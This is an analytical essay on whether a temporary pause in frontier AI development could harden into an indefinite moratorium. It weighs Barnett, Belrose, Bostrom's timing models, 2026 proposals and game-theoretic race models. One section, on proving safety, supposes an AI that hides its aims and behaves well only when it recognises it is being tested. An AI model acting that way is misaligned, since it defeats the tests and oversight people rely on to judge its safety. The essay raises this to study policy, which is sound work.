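# Whether a temporary slowdown of AI development can become an indefinite moratorium

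## What counts as a temporary slowdown and as an indefinite moratorium

Frontier AI companies improve their systems mainly by training larger models on more computer chips and by finding better training methods. Since 2023, researchers, company employees, chief executives and legislators have proposed plans to slow or pause this work so that safety research and regulation can catch up. Most of the plans are meant to be temporary, but their proponents disagree about whether a halt would stay temporary. Some expect governments to keep a halt in force once they have one, and others expect it to break down within a few years.

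Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. *Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) summarises an online debate on pausing AI held that year by a group of forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future. One participant, David Manheim, wrote afterwards that the misleading terms had surprised him most, since many opponents were against something different from what supporters had in mind.

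A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development by a company, a state or several states. A pause is a slowdown that halts a defined activity, such as large training runs, and is meant to end. A pause that binds more than one developer through law or agreement is a moratorium, and a moratorium with no fixed end date is indefinite. An indefinite moratorium is not necessarily permanent, since whoever has the power to lift it may do so after a year.

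A pause has three possible outcomes. It lapses if it ends as planned, collapses if someone resumes the work and the halt breaks down, and converts if it becomes a lasting arrangement. Which one occurs depends largely on the exit condition, meaning the date, test or decision that would end the pause, and on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the deciding body makes no decision. Suppose two laws both provide for a review after one year. If the legislature does nothing, one law expires and the other stays in force. The second law is more likely to become a lasting moratorium, especially if the legislature often fails to act.

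### Length, authorship and enforcement

A halt raises three separate questions: how long it should last, who imposes it, and what makes people comply. Debaters often answer one when the dispute is about another.

A halt can end on a fixed date, end when a condition is met, or be left open-ended. With a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether AI has become safe enough. Some conditions are much harder to meet than others. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers stop shortly before they expect to build something dangerous and use up their lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, he writes, the right length would be 1.9999 years. He also describes a "regulatory" pause, which would end once a working regulator exists. A halt can also combine a date with a condition. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports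 that in late 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, postponed the main training of its next model for at least six weeks and reserved the right to extend the delay if security work fell short.

Bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 show how the length of a pause can depend on the condition for ending it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. That might take only a year or two, but on this description the pause would continue by default. If a later Congress refused to fund the department, developers would be under an open-ended halt that nobody had voted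 for. Neither bill had become law by November 2026.

A company can stop alone, a state can stop every developer on its territory, and several states can agree to stop together. The number of participants limits how long a halt can usefully run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) argues that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and gives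 an advantage to the least responsible developers. Alexander's surgical pause partly answers this objection, because a leading company could in theory carry it out alone, but only while its lead lasts and only if it knows how large that lead is. A company acting alone could therefore declare a halt with no end date and still have to abandon it within months.

A halt may rest on a voluntary promise, national law or a treaty. The House bill provides for fines and up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly breach certain provisions. Among states, the difficulty is verification, or checking that the other parties comply. Participants in the 2023 debate partly agreed on the outline of a workable scheme, in which governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join. An agreement can also be self-enforcing, meaning that it holds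 without a higher authority because each party prefers to keep it given what the others will do.

Most of the detailed plans define the forbidden activity by a compute threshold, which is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. The House bill covers systems from 10^25 FLOP upwards, with a yearly adjustment, while Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24. Any such threshold becomes outdated because algorithmic progress (improvements in method) lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Chips also keep improving during a halt. Unused hardware and methods may accumulate into what the literature calls an overhang, which could cause a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends.

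### Barnett's definition and estimate

Matthew Barnett, who argued against long pauses in the 2023 debate, defined an "indefinite pause" more exactly as legal restrictions that prevent the spread of advanced AI for more than 10 years beyond the date at which it would have spread without regulation, and that have no fixed, predictable expiry. The restrictions need not last for ever. By advanced AI he meant systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per subjective hour.

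Barnett's test counts ten years from the date when unregulated companies would have produced advanced AI, and nobody will ever observe that date. If it is 2030, the restrictions must delay advanced AI until after 2040. If it is 2060, a twenty-year moratorium that began in 2026 might cause hardly any delay, and it would then fail the test. The simpler definition, a moratorium with no fixed end date, can be applied from the legal text alone. It also covers more cases, such as an open-ended ban that legislators repeal after eight months.

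In 2023, Barnett put the chance that society would impose the kind of restrictions he described at between 10 and 50 per cent. He based this range on personal judgement rather than a model or a set of past cases.

He saw roughly three routes to such an outcome. Governments could pass an indefinite ban from the start, out of a general fear of AI similar to the current fear of human cloning. They could impose a temporary halt and later extend it. He cited Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators could set requirements so strict that they work as a ban while development stays legal. For this he cited the United States, where companies may build nuclear plants but nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990.

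Of the three routes, only the extension of a temporary halt is conversion in the sense given above. An outright ban was never temporary, and strict licensing need not involve a halt. Barnett's range is his estimate of how likely a long restriction is by any route, whether or not it begins with a pause. He gave no separate odds for each route, so we can't infer from his range how likely a temporary pause is to become a lasting one.

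### The main proposals and their clocks

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter with thousands of signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months" (DW, 2023). Six months was the minimum, though people remember the proposal as a six-month pause. The signatories also wanted governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not act quickly, and did not say in that sentence how long it should last. Hardly anyone defended the six months as such. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a participant to argue for a simple pause of this kind, Alexander reports, and most people expected companies to spend longer than that preparing their next big model anyway.

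The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, with conditions rather than a date for lifting it. The prohibition should be "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that such AI will be developed safely and controllably, together with strong public buy-in (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Scher and colleagues, like many others, paraphrase this as a prohibition "until" those conditions hold. "Until" would end the prohibition once both conditions are met, whereas "not lifted before" only rules out an earlier end, so a government could satisfy the wording while keeping the ban for much longer. The statement also doesn't specify who would certify a consensus or measure public support. One signatory, writing in Asia Times (2025), presented it as a call for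 a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

The proposals that came out of the AI companies in 2026 are milder. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI's builders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary and that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In the letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the employees say that society "may need the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. In passages quoted by Fortune (2026), they ask for American support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance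 tools for pacing, which they say the world lacks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and developers used the time to make them safer. He did not say how long the measures themselves should last. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, so his plan is a slowdown and not a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The closest Amodei's outline for legislation comes to a pause is a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

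Amodei's objection to pausing mixes how long a pause would last with who would take part. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this reason seems to concern a halt that China does not join. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even then.

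MIRI's draft agreement allows for the longest delay. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence until it can be developed safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

| Proposal | Who would act | What they would do | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI laboratories, or else governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
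| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Unspecified | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | No end before scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A coalition of states led by the US and China | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Until development is safe, potentially decades |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government, with other countries | Develop the tools for a slowdown | None |
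| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies first, then governments | Slow the growth of capabilities without halting it | A hoped-for gain of a year or two |
| House bill, September 2026 | The United States | Pause covered development; ban superintelligence | Pause until a new department is staffed and has set rules; no end date reported for the ban |

### Three expectations about what follows a halt

Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default, mainly because he sees no way for a company to prove that a new system is safe.

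Nora Belrose, another opponent of pausing in the 2023 debate, expects a halt to break down. In the passage Alexander quotes, she predicts that a halt will become harder to enforce each year as training hardware gets cheaper and smaller. She also predicts that progress in countries outside the halt will limit how long it can last, with political pressure to lift it as those countries catch up. Alexander reports that most participants thought a pause would necessarily be temporary, and he agrees. He argues that once people can train an advanced system on a laptop, governments will be unwilling to do what enforcement would require.

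Manheim argues that a moratorium lasts only if governments build institutions to run it. A fixed rule would soon fall behind the technology, so he wants an international body with authority to decide which kinds of model to forbid. Each prohibition would be indefinite, but the body would relax it as safety experts came to agree that a type of system was safe. Scher and colleagues likewise propose a council of leading states and emphasize verification, though they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

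Several of these authors hold more than one of the three expectations. Barnett thinks governments would extend a pause, but that probably only a global police state could sustain one for more than a few decades. Alexander expects technology to defeat any ban eventually, but says that people a century ago would not have believed California could effectively stop house building without a police state. By the end of the debate, Manheim had mostly accepted Barnett's claim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but still doubted that a policy would survive indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

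Some of the disagreement is about how long a pause can last and still count as temporary. Alexander tried an online forecasting model that put the arrival of transformative AI at 2040. Even by severely restricting the world's computing power in the model, he could not push the date past 2070, which he took as some reassurance that a pause would be temporary. But under Barnett's definition, a thirty-year delay with no expiry date is an indefinite pause, and three times the minimum length.

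Barnett and Belrose also look at different actors. Barnett's prediction of extension concerns legislators and regulators, who may keep renewing a ban long after it has become ineffective. Belrose's prediction of breakdown depends on rival states and hardware prices. Evidence that governments renew temporary laws would therefore support Barnett's argument but barely weaken Belrose's.

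## Arguments that a temporary pause would be extended

### The demand for proof

Barnett expected governments to extend a pause mainly because companies might be unable to meet the condition for ending it. A government might halt large training runs and let companies resume once they prove that their next system is safe. But many safety researchers worry most about an AI that hides its aims, even from people who examine it closely. Such a system would pass the same tests as a safe one, so passing them would not prove that a system is safe. Unless researchers find a way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, no company can meet the condition, and the halt continues without a vote to extend it. Barnett did not expect companies to meet this standard in six months, and he doubted that they could do so in decades, or perhaps even centuries.

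Barnett sees no good reason to think this kind of deception is likely. But his prediction only requires regulators to take the possibility seriously enough to demand proof, and they may well do so if fear of deception led to the pause.

Barnett specifies that his argument applies to proof in a strict sense, and a law can require less. Commenters on his essay replied that a pause could come with criteria for ending it. For example, Manheim proposed relaxing prohibitions for one type of system at a time. He compared this to a ban on nuclear test explosions that still lets laboratories learn how to build better power plants. Another commenter thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20 per cent chance of becoming 80 per cent sure of safety, which is far short of proof. However, Manheim also said that he wanted permanent restrictions on any system whose safety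 nobody could prove fairly rigorously. If regulators required such proof before ending a pause, Barnett's argument would apply again.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models a decision to launch an AI system based on evidence instead of proof. The decision-maker has a finished system but does not know how dangerous it is. The initial risk that it would cause a catastrophe is one of seven equally likely values between 1 and 99 per cent. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the decision-maker tests the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes, but the tests rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two,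 unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker can end a pause without proving that the system is safe. But the model assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger, which would not hold for a system that recognised a test and behaved well during it. Regulators who suspected a system of doing this would discount every test it passed. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

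Barnett also makes a version of the argument that does not involve deception. One commenter suggested that society could carefully lift a moratorium once researchers had made enough progress on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Barnett asked how anyone would decide that the progress was enough. He expects that a significant share of people will always call for more research, and that complete consensus may come only long after companies have deployed the technology. If society does go ahead, he says, it will do so against the wishes of many people. This disagreement is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's statement, which makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting the prohibition, but less of a problem for a pause that an ordinary majority can end.

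### Fear of a jump

Barnett's second argument is that the overhang would make governments more reluctant to end a pause the longer it lasts. Capabilities might jump almost overnight when the pause ends, and governments can anticipate this. They might expect a modest jump after one year and a very large one after ten. Barnett thinks they might therefore extend the pause repeatedly or lift it only very slowly, which would have much the same effect as an indefinite moratorium.

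How large the overhang would become is a technical question, but even a large one isn't enough to establish Barnett's conclusion. If the jump grows every year, next year is a worse time to resume than this year. A government that believed this and meant to resume eventually would have a reason to resume immediately, unless it expected safety research to reduce the danger faster than the overhang increased it. Without that expectation, fear of a jump prolongs a pause when officials care much more about an accident during their own time in office than about a worse one later. Politicians may well think this way, but that is an additional assumption.

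A government could also lift the pause gradually, raising the compute threshold in steps and letting companies use their accumulated hardware a little at a time. If it published the dates of the steps in advance and kept to them, the pause would end over several years instead of becoming an indefinite moratorium.

The same accumulation makes a pause harder to maintain, which is why Belrose expects a halt to break down. Bostrom mentions that a government might lift the pause and set off an explosive advance, or keep it in place until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them. As the overhang grows, governments may become more willing to extend a pause but less able to enforce it.

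### Allies with other motives

Barnett expects that a pause adopted for safety might be taken over by people who fear for their jobs or simply prefer things as they are. These groups may be too weak to pass a ban by themselves, but once a ban exists and stays in force by default, they only need to prevent its repeal. Safety researchers could then announce that their work was finished but no longer have the influence to end the pause. One commenter doubted Barnett's prediction because he thought competition would force governments to resume development, but he agreed about this danger. He wrote that people who wanted to protect jobs could easily become far more influential than the safety advocates, so the advocates could not count on controlling when development resumed.

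This worry is reasonable for any broad coalition, but it leaves out the lobbying against a pause. AI companies and their investors would lose money every month of a pause. Bostrom expects that even a campaign for a pause could provoke supporters of AI to push back and the leading firms to unite in playing down the risk. A halt to large training runs would also be a poor way to protect jobs, since employers could keep using existing models and finding new tasks for them. Workers who lost their jobs to those models would have more reason to demand limits on how the models are used than to defend a rule about training.

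Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials introduce it for practical, technical reasons than if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. This is a problem for safety advocates, because the allies who could help them win a pause may later refuse to end it.

Barnett also wrote that people concerned about AI risk almost never demanded immediate strict regulation before 2022, but that such demands were common by 2023. He inferred that more capable systems would lead to stronger demands, and the demands have grown since then. But if growing capabilities drive public concern, a successful pause would remove the cause, at least for the systems it covered. After five years without a startling new model, voters might lose interest. That could help people who wanted to resume development, or it could leave the ban in place because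 nobody was paying attention to it, and it is hard to predict which.

Barnett imagined that a pause could last for centuries if people also came to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. He did not find this particularly plausible, and it would first require a very stable global regime.

### Postponing the launch again and again

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects. The last is that a moratorium presented as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without formally making it permanent. He gives no probability for this. In a footnote, he suggests two ways a pause could be extended indefinitely even if everyone involved wanted to launch superintelligence eventually.

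One argument is that people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute, which would be absurd in any other context. The people in charge of launching an advanced AI system might likewise postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

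A made-up example shows how a pause could continue indefinitely. Suppose launching brings 10 units of harm that day, in risk and political blame, and 15 units of benefit one year later. The decision-makers multiply a harm or benefit by 0.95 for each year before it arrives. They also multiply everything after today by a further 0.5, because they care much more about the present. Launching today is then worth −10 + (0.5 × 0.95 × 15), or about −2.9. Launching next year is worth (0.5 × 0.95 × −10) + (0.5 × 0.95² × 15), or about +2.0.

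| | Launch today | Launch next year |
|---|---|---|
| With the extra factor of 0.5 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Without it | +4.25 | +4.04 |

The decision-makers therefore plan to launch next year. But when next year comes, it has become "today", so the scores are the same as before and they postpone the launch by another year. Without the extra factor, they would launch immediately.

The decision-makers sincerely prefer launching next year to never launching, which is worth zero to them. If they could commit today to launching next year, they would. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless renewed can work as this kind of commitment, provided that renewing it is difficult.

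A large enough benefit would end the postponement. If the cost stays at 10, launching today is better than never launching when the benefit is above about 21, and better than launching next year when it is above about 221. Many people who want to build superintelligence expect enormous benefits, and decision-makers who believed them might not postpone the launch at all.

The result also depends on the drawbacks of resuming coming before the benefits. For a company that loses revenue during a pause, resuming brings money now and any disaster comes later. If the company gains 10 today and loses 15 next year, the value of resuming today is about +2.9 with the extra discount factor and −4.25 without it. Steep discounting would then lead the company to resume too early. A public official who would be blamed for an accident is more likely to face the drawbacks first, so the argument fits governments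 better than companies.

Bostrom's other cause is a change of personnel, which can prolong a pause even if every individual is consistent. People with influence over the launch are usually neither very old nor very sick. They can expect to live for decades, so it may be in their interest to wait a long time for a safer system. By the time the wait is over, they have been replaced by a new cohort who also have decades to live and their own reasons for delay.

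According to Bostrom's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a treaty of unlimited duration in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity do it safely. Those people would have to be born and grow up first, so the officials deciding whether to end the treaty would probably not be the ones who had signed it. Unless the treaty specified when it should end, lifting the ban would be up to these later officials, who might not share the founders' intention to do so.

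Bostrom concedes that if several actors were competing, one would probably go ahead and prevent endless postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor, or a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing. These two cases matter more under a well-enforced moratorium, because a moratorium only works if it suppresses the competition that could otherwise end it. For this reason, Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is at greater risk of becoming permanent than a pause by one leading company.

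### How long would be too long?

To say that a pause has lasted too long, we need some idea of the right length. Bostrom calculates one from the interests of people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. But a launch might also kill everyone, and safety work reduces that risk over time. In his simplest model, the delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

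t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where:

- t* is the best delay, in years, and ln is the natural logarithm;
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone;
- r is the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces that probability (if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105);
- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40 or 0.025;
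- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year who could otherwise have lived for centuries. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance, which happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, this level is about 18.6 per cent. Another year of work would then remove about two percentage points of risk, and the deaths during that year would roughly cancel that benefit. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about 9.4 years to fall to this level, and one that starts at 20 per cent takes about eight months.

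The model gives a level of risk at which to launch, and the launch date depends on how quickly the risk falls to that level. By this standard, a pause that governments extend from six months to nine years is too long only if it continues after the risk has dropped below that level.

The results below come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column adds a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which gives somewhat less weight to years of life in the distant future.

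| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 50%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

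In Bostrom's model, the best delay is short when safety work progresses quickly, and a modest discount rate barely changes it. When progress is slow, the same rate can change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting more than a century. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the model cannot show that a government's pause is too long. One commenter complained that he did not know what to conclude from results ranging from zero to about a thousand years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

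Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause sets a minimum delay of ten years. In the third row from the bottom, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and people discount the future slightly, the best delay is 11.3 years. The definition therefore includes some pauses that would be about the right length by Bostrom's standard.

A commenter objected that, under the model, successive cohorts would postpone the launch forever. If the best delay is three years today, he argued, it will be three years again next year, because the people alive then will also have about 40 years left. This overlooks the safety work done in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it will be 45 per cent after one year, and the best remaining delay will have shrunk from 9.4 years to 8.4, which leaves the launch date unchanged.

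In this simple model, a new cohort of decision-makers can delay the launch. Suppose that the first cohort has 40 years left and that its successors, who take over just before the launch, have 60. The successors have less to fear from waiting, so they would wait until the risk was about 13 per cent, which would take more than three additional years. A third cohort with 60 years left would accept that new date, so the delay would become endless only if each cohort were more patient than the last or raised its estimate of the risk.

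Medical progress could make each cohort more willing to wait. As the ordinary death rate m₀ falls towards m₁, fewer people die while waiting, and the best delay becomes longer. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years might then be sensible, because people would be no more likely to die in that time than they now are in less than 10 years. But in a fuller version of the model, with a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best pause does not become dramatically longer even if the death rate drops immediately to 1 in 1,400.

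A commenter criticised Bostrom for never estimating how likely progress in longevity medicine is, though Bostrom admits it would considerably change his results. Bostrom agreed in the comments that such progress would make a longer wait optimal, but he gave no estimate.

Bostrom's simple model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today. In his fuller model, they must first become capable of building it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the real system. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and then a long period in which little improves. On these assumptions, the best pause often begins once the system exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Halting training earlier would add less safety for each year of delay, and in many of his scenarios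 it would be better to reach that capability sooner. The timetable for safety work is an assumption, however, and someone who expected the hardest problems to take decades would get a different answer.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reached a very different conclusion by counting future generations as well. It argued that so many people could live in the future that a small improvement in humanity's chance of survival outweighs an enormous delay. According to Barnett, the paper implies that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, almost no pause that governments could sustain would be too long, provided it still made AI safer.

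Barnett finds the assumptions behind this result unconvincing. They are that people alive today are replaceable, that the distant future matters as much as the present, that twice the resources are worth twice as much, and that a civilisation which waited a million years would be as valuable as one that did not. Barnett considers the last especially weak, because if human values are so fragile that an AI could easily fail to share them, a million years of cultural and biological change might destroy them too.

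Other dangers would also limit the wait, even for someone who cared mainly about future generations. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of other disasters. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background risk. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic threatened to destroy civilisation during a pause, waiting would stop being worthwhile much earlier than the 2003 figure suggests.

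Most people probably care about both present and future generations, and a small concession to future generations changes Bostrom's 2026 results considerably. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the simple model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay increased from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from almost 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The 10 per cent concession is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that the case for a short pause depends heavily on leaving out future people.

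In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this omission and to much else in the paper. Although he counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, he finds it reckless to publish a calculation that can favour launching at once when the risk of killing everyone is 95 per cent. He points out that many people living today, himself included, care about future generations, so a calculation of their interests should include this concern. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom assumes. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to support his view.

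In his paper, Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this passage a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless recommendation as the mere result of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which question to study and publish first. In a similar exchange with commenters on the forum, Bostrom said that he would not defend the interests of existing people as the correct standard, all things considered, but that they could be one part of a more plausible view and their implications were worth working out.

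Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This would be a separate and demanding condition for ending a pause. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete prohibition. A majority could in principle agree, but no existing institution could hold a global vote, and a pause with this condition would continue by default until someone created one.

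## Game theory on whether rival states would keep a pause

A pause between rival states can end without an agreement to end it if one of them resumes development, openly or in secret. Many critics of a moratorium consider this unavoidable. They argue that a state that stops will fall behind one that continues, so each has to race even if both would be safer pausing. Researchers have examined this argument using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to find the conditions under which a pause would be self-enforcing.

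### A single choice between racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters mainly for the choice of assumptions.

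In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. One state, the leader, may be ahead of the other. Their preferences depend on four quantities:

- the capability gap, which determines how likely the leader is to win if both states behave alike;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the value of winning safely, so that a cost of 3 is three times as bad as a safe win is good;
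- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

A state that races is more likely to beat a rival that pauses. But if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both states, a risk that is absent if a pausing state wins.

The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. They chose 15 per cent as an estimate for catastrophes in general, including a permanent loss of control. The figure is a judgement, because the model requires the difference in danger between racing and pausing, which the surveys did not measure.

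With the 15 per cent filled in, two conditions determine what a state does, where p is the chance that its rival would win if both behaved alike.

- The state keeps a pause that its rival also keeps if C ≥ 6.67 W (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) p − 1.
- The state pauses even though its rival races if C ≥ 5.67 W (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) p − 1.

Both thresholds rise with p, because a state that expects to lose has more to gain from racing. The state that is behind has a p of more than a half, so it is harder to keep in a pause than the leader.

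An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Four situations can arise, depending on the conditions. If a catastrophe would do enough harm, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. If it would do little harm, both race. Between these extremes there may be a trust problem, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Each state would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to race. In the fourth situation, only the leader may pause, because it is likely to win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe, while its rival races for a small chance of overtaking it.

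The table shows how high the cost must be for each situation when the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (W = 1, σ = 0.1).

| Leader's chance of winning if both behave alike | Both race | Trust problem | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
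| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the two states are nearly equal, since a small burst of speed could then decide the contest. The table partly supports this. Between equal states, a joint race remains stable until the cost reaches 8.9, far higher than in the other rows, so near-parity is the hardest case for states that already expect each other to race. But a joint pause also becomes possible at a lower cost between equals (1.6) than in any other row, because neither state is so far behind that it needs to gamble. Equal states that trusted each other could therefore keep a pause that a state far behind its rival would break.

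A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can keep a joint pause when the cost is above about 0.8, and a joint race stops being stable at a cost of 5.9 instead of 8.9. More doubt about whether a sprint would succeed has a similar effect. If σ doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

If human extinction would be hundreds of times as bad as winning is good, a pause is the better choice in every row. Governments are not pausing, so either they do not believe in a risk of this size or the model leaves out something that matters to them. Part of the explanation may be that the model uses the same 15 per cent for both the danger of racing and the speed a racing state gains. Suppose that racing gave the same speed but carried a risk of only 1 per cent. Equal states could then keep a joint pause only if extinction were more than about 38 times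 as bad as winning is good, and a joint race would remain stable up to about 171 times.

The model also leaves out any downside to delay. Each state has the same chance of winning whether both race or both pause, and a joint race only adds risk, so each state must prefer a joint pause. A government that wanted the medical or economic benefits of superintelligence ten years earlier might not prefer the pause.

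A third assumption, that one state still wins safely when both pause, matters more for the question of an indefinite moratorium. In the model, "pausing" means taking the time to develop superintelligence with full precautions, so part of the reward for pausing is the chance to win at the end. Under a moratorium with no end date, there may never be a winner. The model gives some support to the claim that rivals could keep a temporary pause, but it does not cover an indefinite moratorium.

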